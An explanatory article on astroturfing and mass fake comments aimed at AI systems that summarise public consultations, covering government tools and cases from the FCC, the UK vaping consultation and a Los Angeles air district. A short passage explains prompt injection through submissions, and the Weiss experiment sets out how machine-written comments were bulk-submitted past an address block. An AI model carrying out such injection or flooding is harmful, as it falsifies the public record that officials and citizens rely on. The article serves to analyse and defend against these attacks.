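# Astroturfing and flooding of AI systems that summarise public opinion

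## How do governments use AI to read public comments?

Before a government body settles a rule or policy, it often invites anyone to comment on the proposal. This is called a public consultation, or notice and comment in US federal rulemaking. A large consultation brings in more text than officials can comfortably read, and since about 2023 several governments have used language models to sort, count and summarise it. An aggregator is any system that turns many submissions into counts, themes, a summary or a consensus statement.

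Astroturfing means making a campaign run by a few people look like spontaneous support from many. Flooding means sending so many submissions that they shift the result or overwhelm the people who read them. Both practices are older than aggregators, and either can lead an aggregator to report opinions that the public does not hold.

### What a consultation is for

Governments deliberately keep public comment open, and companies, trade associations, charities and private citizens all take part. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs US rulemaking, requires only that a commenter be a "person", according to Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking*, an essay from ChatGPT's first months. The UK government runs around 600 consultations a year, some of which draw more than 100,000 responses, according to *Consult Evaluation* (2025) by the Incubator for AI, a UK government team that builds AI tools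 for civil servants.

Officials read public comments for reasons and evidence. As Brookings explains, US law generally neither requires nor allows an agency to decide by public opinion. Agencies look instead for substantive and technical information, such as a cost that the drafters missed or a problem that they did not anticipate, and one letter with a good measurement in it can matter more than ten thousand identical ones. Comments are also a poor gauge of public opinion because the people who submit them are self-selected. The UK transport ministry's guidance therefore encourages analysts to write "a dominant view was" rather than "47% of respondents felt", according to the Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025).

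Governments and journalists still quote the totals from public consultations. *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), published by Canada's industry ministry, ISED, gives the number of respondents, over 11,300, and calls the consultation the largest in the ministry's history. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* then counted how often each topic came up in the submissions and reported a divided public. Advocacy groups know that such totals get repeated. Mass comment campaigns, in which organisers get many real people to send the same or similar text, are lawful and common. Brookings reports that most observers dismiss their influence on agency decisions, yet the campaigns persist, and some researchers liken them to lobbying in Congress. Anyone who wants to influence the people who read the totals has a reason to inflate them.

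### From inbox to summary

Governments use different software, but the work tends to run through the same steps, though not always in this order.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Web forms, uploads, letters | One record per submission, with its text and whatever the sender disclosed |
| Removal of duplicates | All the records | Groups of identical or nearly identical texts, with the size of each group |
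| Grouping by topic | Batches of texts | A short list of themes |
| Stance labelling | One text and the proposal | A label: supports, opposes or neutral |
| Theme counts | Each text and the list of themes | Theme tags on each text, then totals and a ranking |
| Written summary | Themes, totals and sample texts | A few pages of prose |
| Human review | Themes, tags or draft prose | Corrections |

Most US agencies take comments through Regulations.gov. The site screens visitors with a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell humans from bots, and at the time of the Brookings essay it capped automated submissions at 50 a minute or 500 an hour. Agencies also have software that groups comments with similar text, including near-duplicates, which repeat another comment with small changes of wording. An official can then read a form letter once and note how many people sent it.

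Governments use language models mostly in the middle of the process. DSIT's *Consult*, a transparency record from Britain's technology ministry, describes each prompt in one pipeline. The Incubator for AI's tool, Consult, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o in the version of May 2025. The model is first prompted to add background to the consultation question so that it makes sense on its own. It then labels every free-text answer as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. The software uses those labels to sort the answers into batches, and the model lists the topics in each batch. For a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, the list might include "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper". In two further steps, the model merges the lists from all the batches and rewrites the topics in neutral language. Finally, it goes through the answers again one at a time, tags each with any topics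 it mentions, and gives a reason for the choice. An answer can have several tags or none.

The agree-or-disagree label helps decide which batch an answer joins, so a mistake at the second prompt can affect the themes. The merging step applies only to topics. DSIT describes no step that groups identical answers, and the team's only pre-processing is formatting the data. Ten thousand copies of one letter would therefore enter as ten thousand answers, unless the department running the consultation had set them aside first.

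Once every answer is tagged, the software counts the tags and ranks the themes, and civil servants use a dashboard to write the report. People can check the list of themes, the tags on individual answers, or both, and governments differ a good deal in how much of each they check.

### Tools in use

Much of what outsiders know about how US federal agencies use AI comes from inventories the agencies must publish. The US Department of Transportation's *DOT Consolidated Super Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) attributes this requirement to the Advancing American AI Act, an executive order and a White House budget office memorandum. The 2024 inventory from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) includes a project at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which HHS's *Using Generative AI for Stance Analysis of Public Comments* describes. The CDC began in July 2023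 with comments on an amendment to its foreign quarantine regulation. Its analysts first tried topic modelling, which uses statistics to group texts by the words they share, and sentiment analysis, which scores how positive or negative a text sounds. They then added a generative model to identify stance, meaning whether a comment supports, opposes or is neutral on the proposal. Stance can differ from sentiment, since an angry comment may support a rule that would restrict the people its writer is angry with.

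The CDC chose a general model over a classifier trained on hand-labelled comments. Its team reasoned that a classifier trained on the arguments about one rule might fail on the next, while a general model could work across rules. The entry gives no accuracy figures, and HHS marks the documentation of the model's training and evaluation data as missing or not available. In 2024 the project was at the "Implementation and Assessment" stage. By August 2026 the CDC was using the tool, according to a Bloomberg report excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

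According to the same report, the US Department of Transportation uses agentic AI, software that carries out a chain of tasks with little supervision, to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. An earlier department project, ITS JPO's *Categorizing Public Comments for CAFE Rulemakings*, tried different AI approaches on comments about fuel economy standards.

Britain has published far more about how well its tools perform. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, an archived government page, puts the estimated cost of analysing consultations at £20 million a year. It also reports that in an early live test of Consult, on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, reviewers left the tool's themes unchanged for 60% of responses. In a larger test in 2025, 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers to 17 questions from a Department for Work and Pensions consultation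 on health and disability benefits. Reviewers saw one answer at a time, with the themes Consult had given it, and could change those themes by ticking or unticking boxes.

To score the result, the Incubator for AI used a standard measure called F1, which it worked out for each answer and then averaged. Recall is the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult also found. Precision is the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer accepted. F1 is their harmonic mean:

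F1 = 2 / (1/recall + 1/precision)

If the reviewer chooses themes A and C and Consult had given only A, recall is 0.5, precision is 1 and F1 is about 0.67. Over 70,738 answers with a single reviewer, Consult's average F1 was 0.816, and the reviewer changed nothing in 73% of them. In an earlier phase, two people reviewed each of 17,000 answers. They agreed with each other less, with an F1 of 0.710 and identical themes 65% of the time. Corrections barely changed the ranking of themes. Among themes that appeared in at least 5% of answers to a question, the average shift was half a place and the largest was three places.

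These scores are good, but the way the team obtained them has a weakness. Reviewers started from Consult's answer and spent a median of 19 seconds on each review. People tend to stick with a first suggestion, which psychologists call anchoring. The Department for Transport tested its own tool, CAT, which it built with the Alan Turing Institute on Google's Gemini models, both with and without this risk. F1 was 0.75 when people tagged the responses without seeing the tool's output, and 0.93 when researchers edited the tool's tags. The two tests used different consultations, so anchoring may not explain the whole gap, but it probably explains some of it. The comparison between 0.816 and 0.710 is also complicated because policy experts gave more feedback on the themes between the two phases.

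An annex to the Consult evaluation covers responses submitted through a campaign on a third-party website, which the Incubator for AI processed separately from the other responses. In the first phase, Consult's agreement with the reviewers was only about 0.46 and 0.42, and the reviewers' agreement with each other was about 0.48. In the second phase, with one reviewer per answer, Consult's score rose to 0.86. The evaluators found this encouraging but did not explain the increase. Because the score nearly doubled on the same sort of text, it reflects the set-up of the review at least as much as the tool.

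The UK government announced that Consult would soon handle major consultations "without officials manually reviewing every response individually", although officials would always review the themes and could look through the sorted responses on the dashboard. The transport ministry made a similar choice for CAT, which has analysed 200,000 responses in live use. CAT makes several passes over the shuffled responses to propose themes, and officials check the list against a random sample of responses. A group of models then tags every response, and CAT keeps a theme for a response only if a majority of the models assigned it. Human checks of the tags are optional.

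The ministry assigned people to the themes because CAT can miss some. In the blind test, it found about 75% of the themes that human analysts had found, and a theme missing from the list is never counted. A random sample is a sensible guard against such omissions, but it gives less protection against a flood, since submissions that make up half of all responses will also make up about half of the sample. CAT's confidence intervals have the same limit because they don't account for whether the senders were real. The Department for Transport produces them by drawing repeatedly from the responses received and recalculating each theme's share, which measures how much the share would vary with a different but comparable set of responses.

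Canada went furthest in publishing text written by a model. Its consultation ran through October 2025 and produced over 64,600 answers to 26 questions. ISED, the ministry in charge, used a commercial survey tool and its own classification pipeline, which combined models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The pipeline cleaned the answers, sorted them into themes and subthemes, and classified them by question, policy area and sentiment. Human reviewers checked the work at several stages and ensured a success rate of at least 90% in sorting answers. ISED does not explain how it measured that rate. If it held across the whole consultation, up to about 6,460 answers could have been misclassified.

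ISED's staff paraphrased some of the pipeline's prose in the published report and copied some of it directly, without marking which sentences were which. The report describes a "general consensus among participants" in some places and people divided between optimism and scepticism in others. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) then repeated the report's five key themes in nearly the same words. BetaKit's article *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start* argued that the method would face severe scrutiny in any scientific peer review. To its credit, ISED published the submissions themselves, which allowed journalists to do their own count. When BetaKit asked for more detail on how the AI classification was weighted, the minister's office pointed to the public summary and the data file.

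Other aggregators collect people's reactions to one another's views. On Polis, an online platform that Taiwan's vTaiwan process made well known, participants write short statements and vote anonymously on other people's, and software looks for patterns in the votes. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) describes a project that added a language model to Polis to summarise the arguments and cluster similar ones. It also surveys systems in which the model writes new statements that it predicts will win more support than anything the participants wrote. The Habermas Machine, from researchers at Google DeepMind, also writes new text, drafting a group statement from the members' written opinions. Governments have so far relied on such tools much less than on sorting and counting ordinary comments.

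### Capture and the routes to it

An aggregator is captured when its report reflects an attacker's wishes instead of the views of the people consulted. High accuracy does not prevent this, because even an aggregator with a perfect F1 score would faithfully summarise fabricated submissions. The British evaluations measure whether the software sorts responses as a person would, not whether anyone holds the views expressed.

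An attacker can submit enough comments on a theme to move it up the ranking or add a new one to the list. Submissions that differ in wording do this better than copies, because software that sorts texts by similarity will group the copies together. Brookings warns that a mass of varied and seemingly substantive comments would also take up agency staff time, which might appeal to someone who only wants to delay a rule.

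A less conspicuous method is prompt injection, in which an attacker includes text in a submission that a language model treats as an instruction instead of as material to summarise. This can work because of how these pipelines build their prompts. Consult, for example, inserts the answers into a prompt template, so the model receives the officials' instructions and the respondents' answers as one piece of text. An attacker who succeeds this way may not need to send many submissions.

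The remaining route is to use other people's identities. A malattributed comment is one filed under a real person's name without that person's consent. The law professor Michael Herz coined the term after the US communications regulator received millions of such comments, along with others filed under the names of people who did not exist. Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one actor takes part under many invented or borrowed identities. Borrowed names make a flood of comments from one actor look like the views of many people, and they get around any rule that limits each person to one submission. Most real attacks would combine the routes.

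The proposed defences work at different stages. An AI-text detector estimates whether a passage was written by a language model. A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a distinct real person, and it need not reveal who. Bridging lets anyone take part but ranks statements by their support across groups that usually disagree, instead of by total support.

Even a perfect detector would show only whether AI wrote a comment, which may not matter much. Many people now write with AI, and it can help someone who has a view but has never seen a regulatory comment. Brookings gives the example of a person who asks a chatbot for a comment in favour of a fireworks rule, because fireworks can be traumatic for small children and pets. Although software wrote the sentences, the opinion and the reason are the sender's, and the sender read the text and chose to send it. A synthetic submission,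 by contrast, is produced by software and presented as the view of a person who did not form or approve it.

The term "fake comments" often covers three different practices: writing comments with AI, sending them in bulk, and using someone's name without consent. Each can happen without the others. A retired nurse might have a chatbot tidy up a comment she wrote and submits under her own name. Twenty thousand union members might sign and send the same letter, perhaps without using AI. Someone might write a single comment by hand and file it under a neighbour's name without permission.

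In *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Skerry (2026) argues that agencies should not use AI in rulemaking at all, but she seeks no limit on people who use it to write or edit their own comments. She also supports mass comment campaigns that don't use AI. She objects to bots that submit comments that reflect no real person's views.

An intermediate case is harder to judge. A campaign might use a language model to write a differently worded letter for each supporter, who reads, approves and sends it. The signatures and opinions would all be genuine, but software that compares texts could have trouble telling the letters from ones that a single person made up. Skerry advises advocates to be wary of vendors who offer AI-generated comments until more is known about them.

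## What happened in the largest known floods of fake comments?

Investigators and researchers have reconstructed two large floods of fake comments in detail. One reached the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and internet companies in the United States, in 2017. The other reached the UK's Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) in 2023. In each case the fake comments outnumbered all other responses by more than three to one, and nobody has shown that a language model wrote any of them.

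### The net neutrality docket of 2017

Net neutrality is the principle that broadband companies should treat all content equally, without blocking it, slowing it down or charging extra to speed it up. The Obama administration turned the principle into rules. The broadband industry sued to stop them and lost, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021) recounts. Under President Trump, the FCC proposed to repeal the rules. It received a record of more than 22 million comments and voted for repeal in December 2017.

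In May 2021 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, published the results of an investigation into those comments. She concluded that nearly 18 million of them were fake, according to the legal news site Law&Crime, which quotes her report. About 8.5 million of the fakes supported repeal and were malattributed, meaning that they used the names and personal details of real people who had not agreed to them. Another 9.3 million supported the existing rules and used invented names, according to James's press release, reprinted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2021). A 19-year-old college student in California submitted about 7.7 million of these, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. The investigators did not class the remaining comments, a little over 4 million, as fake.

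The campaign behind the 8.5 million fake comments was paid for by Broadband for America, which Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) describes as a coalition of major internet providers and trade groups. The campaign cost $4.2 million, or about 50 cents per fake comment. The true cost per comment was a little lower, because the money also paid for about half a million letters to Congress (Arbel, *New York Attorney General*, Associated Press, 2021).

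James's investigators found that the coalition hoped the comments it paid for, along with press outreach and filings from sympathetic economists, would give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for repeal. One broadband executive, himself a former FCC chairman, told colleagues by email that Pai should have the comments "so he can talk about the large number of comments supporting his position". Pai already held that position and US agencies do not decide by head count, so the industry wanted the comments to give him a large number to quote.

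### How the lead generators obtained consent, or made it up

The industry could have run an ordinary, lawful mass comment campaign. Its contractors hired lead generators, which are firms that collect people's names and contact details and sell them on. About 80% of the industry's comments were supposed to come from a marketing method called co-registration, which works as follows:

1. A website offers visitors something free or cheap in return for their personal details. The offers in this campaign included discounted children's films and free trials of "male enhancement" products.
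2. Next to the offer, the visitor sees an invitation to join the campaign against net neutrality.
3. If the visitor accepts, the lead generator stores the person's details with a record of consent and passes them to whoever hired it.
4. The campaign uses the record to file a comment with the FCC in the visitor's name.

The organisers expected advertisements on other websites to bring in the remaining 20%.

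In each case, James wrote, the lead generators "simply resorted to fraud in order to meet their goals". Even honest co-registration would have been weak evidence of public feeling, since the visitors had come for the reward.

The best-documented forgery took place at the end of a chain of contractors. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign” That Spawned Millions Of Fake* describes the chain. Broadband for America hired a political consultancy. The consultancy hired another company, which hired a small Californian advertising firm to place advertisements and collect people's consent. James's 2021 report did not name that firm, but BuzzFeed News had already identified it as LCX Digital.

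LCX claimed that its advertisements had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to have comments filed in their names, but none of them had agreed. LCX had copied the names and contact details of about 1.4 million people from records stolen in a data breach and dumped online in 2016. It took most of the others, about 100,000, from a list it had supplied a year earlier for a different FCC proceeding. A second Californian firm, Lead ID, separately fabricated responses for another 1.5 million people, according to The Independent.

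Forged consent is hard to detect in a spreadsheet because an invented row looks just like a real one. If nobody on a list of 1.5 million people had agreed to anything, a few dozen phone calls to people on the list would almost certainly have revealed the forgery, but each company in the chain could rely on the next one's assurance that the consent was real.

James found that the organisers had ignored red flags, but she found no evidence that the broadband companies or their lobbying firm had direct knowledge of the fraud. She therefore did not find that they had broken New York law, though she said their conduct raised serious concerns. The lack of evidence does not clear them, because a funder with several contractors between itself and the forger is unlikely to have direct knowledge, whether or not it would have wanted to know. Techdirt (2023), a technology blog, complained that the report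 did not name any of the broadband companies.

The student on the other side, working alone with automated software and made-up names, filed nearly as many comments as the industry got for $4.2 million. Stolen identities were not necessary to reach that volume. Their advantage was that the comments came with real names and contact details, which would look genuine to anyone who checked whether the commenters existed.

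### How the fraud came out

People outside the FCC suspected fraud well before the vote. Fortune (2017) reported that in July 2017 a group opposed to the net neutrality rules announced it had found 1.3 million fake comments from France, Russia, Germany and suspect web domains. By that November, James's predecessor, Eric Schneiderman, had repeatedly asked the FCC for details and received no answer, so his office put up a website where people could search the comments for their own names and report any they had not written. The search was imprecise, since it could also turn up comments from namesakes and comments that the person really had sent in earlier proceedings.

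Many people whose names were used objected, or their families did. One comment urging repeal used the name of Kenneth Langsam, a resident of Nassau County, New York, who had died seven years earlier. Another New Yorker told investigators that someone had used their dead father's name "to try to make an unpopular decision look the opposite". Fake comments also used the names of two sitting senators, the Democrat Jeff Merkley and the Republican Pat Toomey.

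Complaints of this kind can show that comments are fake, but not who made them. In 2019, BuzzFeed News reporters examined millions of the comments and traced many of them to LCX. Two years later, more than three years after the repeal, James's investigators reached the same conclusions and added details of the industry's internal emails, the budget and the contractors' false claims.

### Who paid

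James announced settlements in two rounds.

| Year | Firms | Fake comments or responses | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Fluent, Opt-Intelligence, React2Media | About 5.4 million, nearly all of them fraudulent | More than $4.4 million |
| 2023 | LCX, Lead ID, Ifficient | More than 3.8 million | $615,000 |

Fluent, responsible for about 4.8 million comments, paid $3.7 million of the 2021 total. The 2021 settlements also required the three firms to change how they run advocacy campaigns. Techdirt called the second round of settlements, which Insurance Journal (2023) reported, a "wrist slap". That round came to about 16 cents per fabricated response, compared with about 80 cents in the first.

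Together the six firms paid about $5 million, somewhat more than the whole campaign had cost. Part of this was disgorgement, the return of money earned through the misconduct. The broadband companies paid nothing toward the settlements. The settlements may deter lead generators, but a trade group that wants many comments and takes care not to ask where they come from has less reason to worry.

The three firms that settled in 2021 also worked on more than 100 other campaigns. They helped to generate over a million comments to the FCC, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, as well as 3.5 million signatures on letters and petitions. James found that LCX had "fabricated all or nearly all of the records of consent" in at least three of these campaigns, though she did not report that all the comments and signatures were fraudulent. The net neutrality docket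 is therefore probably not the only one with forged names. She recommended that agencies hold advocacy groups and their vendors responsible for the comments they submit for other people, and adopt technical safeguards against unauthorised automated submissions.

### The UK vaping consultation of 2023

The British case began in October 2023, when the government proposed to phase out smoking by banning tobacco sales to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009. It also proposed measures against vaping by children, including restrictions on cheap disposable vapes. The consultation ran for eight weeks, until 6 December. It had 71 questions, according to *The UK Tobacco and Vapes Bill (2023/4)*, a study of how the tobacco and nicotine industries argued against the plans. Most respondents could skip any question, and 27 questions had a box for comments of up to 300 words.

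The UK Department of Health and Social Care received 118,756 responses to its consultation on smoking and youth vaping. It discarded 90,835 of them, which the government's official response, *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024), attributes to "automated programmes, commonly known as bots". Officials based this judgement on how the data had arrived, including many duplicates sent in quick succession from a small number of internet addresses. They analysed the remaining 27,921 responses, 896 from organisations and the rest from individuals.

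Among valid respondents who answered the question, 79.6% agreed with restricting the sale and supply of disposable vapes, 18% disagreed and 2.4% did not know. A smaller majority, 69%, wanted the restrictions to be a ban. The government announced a ban on disposables, which went ahead.

The department seems to have separated valid and automated responses early. On the day the consultation closed, it put the number of responses at around 25,000, according to Drink and Drugs News' *Majority of public behind ‘smokefree generation’ plans, says government*. That is close to the final number of valid responses and far below 118,756. Either officials had already set the automated responses aside, or most of them arrived in the last hours.

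In early 2024, the official response disclosed the number of bots but not what they had answered. Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath reported the answers in October 2026 in *Examining the nature of bot responses to public health consultations*, published in the journal *Tobacco Control*. They had requested the responses from DHSC under the Freedom of Information Act. The department refused their first request because of the cost. It refused a narrower one under exemptions for national security and law enforcement, because the request covered metadata and demographic details. When they asked only for the content of the responses, it sent a summary table and a data file.

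Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), a news blog's detailed account of the study, reports that none of the discarded responses contained any free text. All but two of them answered just three questions. Over 99.9% of these disagreed with restrictions on disposable vapes and gave social media as where the sender had heard about the consultation. The sender apparently had no interest in the rest of the plan, including the proposal to end legal tobacco sales to a whole generation. If DHSC had counted these responses, the majority for restrictions would have become an apparent majority of 81.3% against them.

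Maani and Gilmore could not check whether DHSC had classified the responses correctly. This matters because the answers alone do not prove that bots gave them. If a popular social media account had told its followers to open the form, oppose the restrictions and skip everything else, tens of thousands of real people might have sent nearly identical answers, and DHSC would have been wrong to discard them. The evidence on how the responses arrived, above all the small number of internet addresses, counts against this explanation. DHSC's conclusion is very likely right, but outsiders have to take it largely on trust because DHSC described that evidence in two sentences and did not release the underlying data.

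### Were they "AI bots"?

Much of the press coverage in 2026 attributed the responses to AI. The Guardian described the episode as an attempt to use AI to derail health policy. Bowthorpe (2026) wrote in *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’*, an article for the medical news site Doctors.net.uk, that "artificial intelligence bots" had created more than three-quarters of the responses.

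The research does not support the label. Maani and Gilmore described bots and automated responses without naming any technology, and the government referred only to automated programmes. *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026), the announcement from Gilmore's university, the University of Bath, does not mention AI either. It makes the narrower and better claim that the study is the first in a peer-reviewed journal to document automated interference on this scale in an official consultation on health.

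The sender also had little need for a language model. ChatGPT had been available for almost a year and could have filled the 27 comment boxes with varied, plausible arguments, but the sender left every box empty. A short script of a kind programmers have written for decades can give the same three answers 90,000 times. The sender may have used an AI tool to write the script, but there is no evidence of that.

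These were still synthetic submissions, as were the 7.7 million comments from the Californian student.

The empty text boxes also limited the damage. DHSC used topic modelling to group individuals' written answers, and at least two officials then reviewed the groups and gave each a theme. Responses without text could not have added a theme or moved one up the list. They could have changed only the tick-box percentages, although newspapers and ministers tend to quote those figures.

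### Who sent them?

Nobody has publicly identified the sender. Maani and Gilmore wrote that they could not determine the source, intent or commercial sponsorship from the information they received. But they thought the scale and one-sidedness of the responses suggested a coordinated campaign, which they said would fit earlier efforts by the tobacco industry to manipulate consultations. Their example was the UK consultation on plain cigarette packaging, in which 665,989 of 668,433 responses came from campaigns.

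The comparison offers some evidence about motive but less about method, because a campaign response may come from a real person who signed a form letter rather than from a respondent invented by a program.

DHSC's figures give another reason for caution. It required all respondents to declare any links to the tobacco industry, and 307 valid respondents declared them. Of those who answered the question on disposables, 64% supported restrictions, and 54% supported a ban. The figures don't rule out tobacco companies' involvement, because people who declare their links openly may not resemble whoever would pay for a covert campaign. But they do suggest that the industry was not united behind disposable vapes. Makers and sellers of disposables had a more direct interest in the question, though that doesn't prove they were involved, and DHSC did not ask respondents about links to the vaping industry.

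### Comparing the two cases

How the fraud came to light depended largely on whether the identities were real or invented. The broadband industry's contractors used the identities of real people, who could search for their names, complain to a prosecutor and talk to reporters. The student's comments used invented identities, so there were no victims to come forward, and as far as anyone has reported, the British comments had none either. When identities are invented, an agency has to rely much more on technical records, which it usually holds itself and may not want to share.

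The direction of the fakes mattered too. In the US docket, 8.5 million fake comments supported repeal and 9.3 million opposed it, so they would nearly have cancelled out in a simple tally. An official who removed only the comments under stolen names would have made the count less accurate, because the student's millions of fake comments would have remained. Partial cleaning is a danger because each side in a political fight has a motive to look for the other side's fakes. In Britain, practically all the fakes took the same side on one question, and removing them restored the majority among the remaining respondents.

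The British department also removed the bots before it analysed the responses, whereas the FCC voted while a state prosecutor was still asking it for information. Even so, the fake comments may not have caused the repeal. Pai supported it regardless of them, and in its own emails the industry treated the comments as cover for a decision it already expected. The harm was to the public record, which for several years appeared to contain millions of opinions that the people named had never expressed.

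A DHSC spokesperson told the Guardian that the department's controls "worked effectively in this case", which is fair. Maani replied that "what we can't catch, we don't know about". The British sender made detection easy by submitting tens of thousands of nearly identical forms through a few connections, and LCX copied its names from a leak that reporters could also find. More careful campaigns may have gone unnoticed, so the known cases are probably a poor guide to what a competent attacker can do.

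The United States did more than Britain to hold those responsible to account. James's office traced the money from Broadband for America to the firms that forged the consents, and six of those firms paid penalties. The British department excluded the fake responses from its results but has not said publicly who sent them, and Maani and Gilmore could not identify the senders from the data it released.

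## What has generative AI changed?

The fake comments sent to the FCC in 2017 were repetitive, which made them easier to find. Weiss, in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished*, describes one campaign of 1.3 million comments in which software assembled sentences from interchangeable phrases, such as "I strongly", "I want to" and "I'd like to". A sentence with eight slots and three phrases for each slot has 3⁸, or 6,561, possible versions, but they all share a template. An analyst who works out the template can identify the comments built from it.

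Generative AI, software that writes new text on request, can produce thousands of comments on one theme without reusing a template. Researchers demonstrated this three years before ChatGPT appeared. It is much less certain how often anyone has since used it to fake public opinion.

### Two early experiments

Max Weiss wanted to know whether a federal website would accept machine-written comments in bulk, and whether readers would notice them. In October 2019 he tested this on the page for comments on Idaho's plan to add work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. He generated the comments with the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released earlier that year.

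Weiss downloaded 18,896 comments that people had sent about similar plans in 17 other states. He changed the names of states, cities and governors to Idaho's and trained the model on the result. The model then produced 179,034 different comments. Weiss read 2,082 of them and kept 1,001 that were coherent and relevant.

A short script opened the comment page, filled in and submitted one comment, waited for a random time and started again. The first 897 comments came from a single internet address at Weiss's university. The site then blocked that address, so the script sent the remaining 104 from 20 others in Seattle and Frankfurt. When the comment period closed, Weiss's comments made up 1,001 of the 1,810 in the docket, or 55%. He told the agency which ones were his and withdrew them.

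He also showed a random mix of his generated comments and other people's real ones to 108 online workers who had passed a screening test. They classified 49.6% correctly, about what guessing would achieve. They judged 69% of the generated comments and 67% of the real ones to be human-written. A few of the real comments still contained the words "Insert Comment Here", apparently left over from a campaign's form.

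This result is better evidence about hurried readers than about officials. The workers saw the comments one at a time and spent about 13 seconds on each, whereas an official with the server's logs could have noticed that 897 comments came from one address. Weiss had also thrown out half of the comments he read. He did not try to push the docket in one direction. The model reproduced the mix of opinions in the comments he had trained it on, so more of the fakes opposed the plan than supported it.

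In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University tested how state legislators respond to such letters, an experiment they describe in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. GPT-3, the successor to Weiss's model, wrote more letters based on the students' examples. The researchers then sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 legislators and compared how often the students' letters and GPT-3's letters got a reply.

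Legislators answered the model's letters less often than the students', but only by about two percentage points. The two rates were practically the same on gun control and health. On education, the model's letters had a slightly higher reply rate, though the difference could easily be chance. The students' letters did better on policing, reproductive rights and taxes, but only by about four points.

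Kreps and Kriner reasoned that a busy office would not answer a letter that looked robotic. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, since an office that sends everyone the same acknowledgement would treat both kinds of letter alike. Some recipients caught mistakes. One of the model's letters introduced its writer as Rebecca Johnson, "a single father raising a daughter", and the model sometimes struggled to stick to a right-wing position on guns. Newer models make far fewer such mistakes, so an attacker today would have little need to read through the drafts as Weiss did.

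### The Southern California air district

The best-known case of suspected AI use comes from Los Angeles. The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around the city. Its staff spent nearly two years on two rules meant to move households from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones. The rules would have set rising sales targets for electric heat pumps and put a fee on each gas appliance, starting at $50 for a water heater and $100 for a furnace, but would not have banned gas appliances. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths.

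In June 2025 the district's board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5 and sent them back to a committee. It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing them, while most agenda items draw only a handful of comments. In February 2026 the Los Angeles Times traced the emails to a company called CiviClick, in an investigation that Government Technology reprinted as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. CiviClick describes itself as "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform".

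Matt Klink, the public affairs consultant who hired CiviClick, had publicly taken credit for the campaign in August 2025, in a sponsored article in the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections. He said that CiviClick had guaranteed its results and that the platform "made the ultimate difference". CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told the magazine that the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region from its own database of advocates. On those figures, roughly one person in 25 sent a message. If that is what happened, this was an ordinary, lawful mass comment campaign. But the article was advertising, and both men had a reason to present the campaign as popular and effective.

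The volume of emails made the district's staff suspicious. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, an article for the clean-energy news site Canary Media, that staff asked 172 people whose names appeared on the emails whether they knew about them. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about it.

Five replies are too few to show how many of the 20,000 emails were genuine, and the district said so. Three of the five people (60%) said they had known nothing about their email. Even if the five had been a random sample of all the senders, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 15% to about 95%, and they were not a random sample because they chose to answer. Among the 172 people contacted, anywhere from 3 to 170 could have known nothing about their email. Two hundred answers from a random sample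 would have reduced the margin of error to about seven percentage points either way, so the question could have been answered, at least while people still remembered what they had sent.

Staff also found an email thanking the district's own executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his agency had written. Several messages that appeared to be from different people came from the same CiviClick address. The shared address looks suspicious but doesn't prove forgery, because a platform can send mail for many willing supporters from one account. In March 2026 Nastri told the board that the agency was considering a secure portal for future comments and a "more aggressive" way to check the emails.

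Klink defended the campaign in a statement to the Los Angeles Times. He said the district had done a poor job of telling people what the rules would cost, and that CiviClick had helped residents voice their concerns directly to board members. He did not say who had paid for the campaign. Klink is a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the parent company of Southern California Gas. The gas company publicly opposed the rules, but the connection does not show that it or Sempra funded the emails.

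### Did CiviClick use AI?

Government Technology's headline calls the comments AI-generated, but the article says nobody had established how the campaign used AI. CiviClick's website offered "artificial intelligence message assistance", and the company had not answered the reporters' questions. Clevinger has since denied to both the newspaper and Takemura that he used AI in this campaign, although he confirmed that his company offers clients AI tools to personalise messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, told Takemura that he was "highly skeptical" of the denial. The company's drafts and its records of what each supporter agreed to would probably show whether and how the campaign used AI, but outsiders have not seen them.

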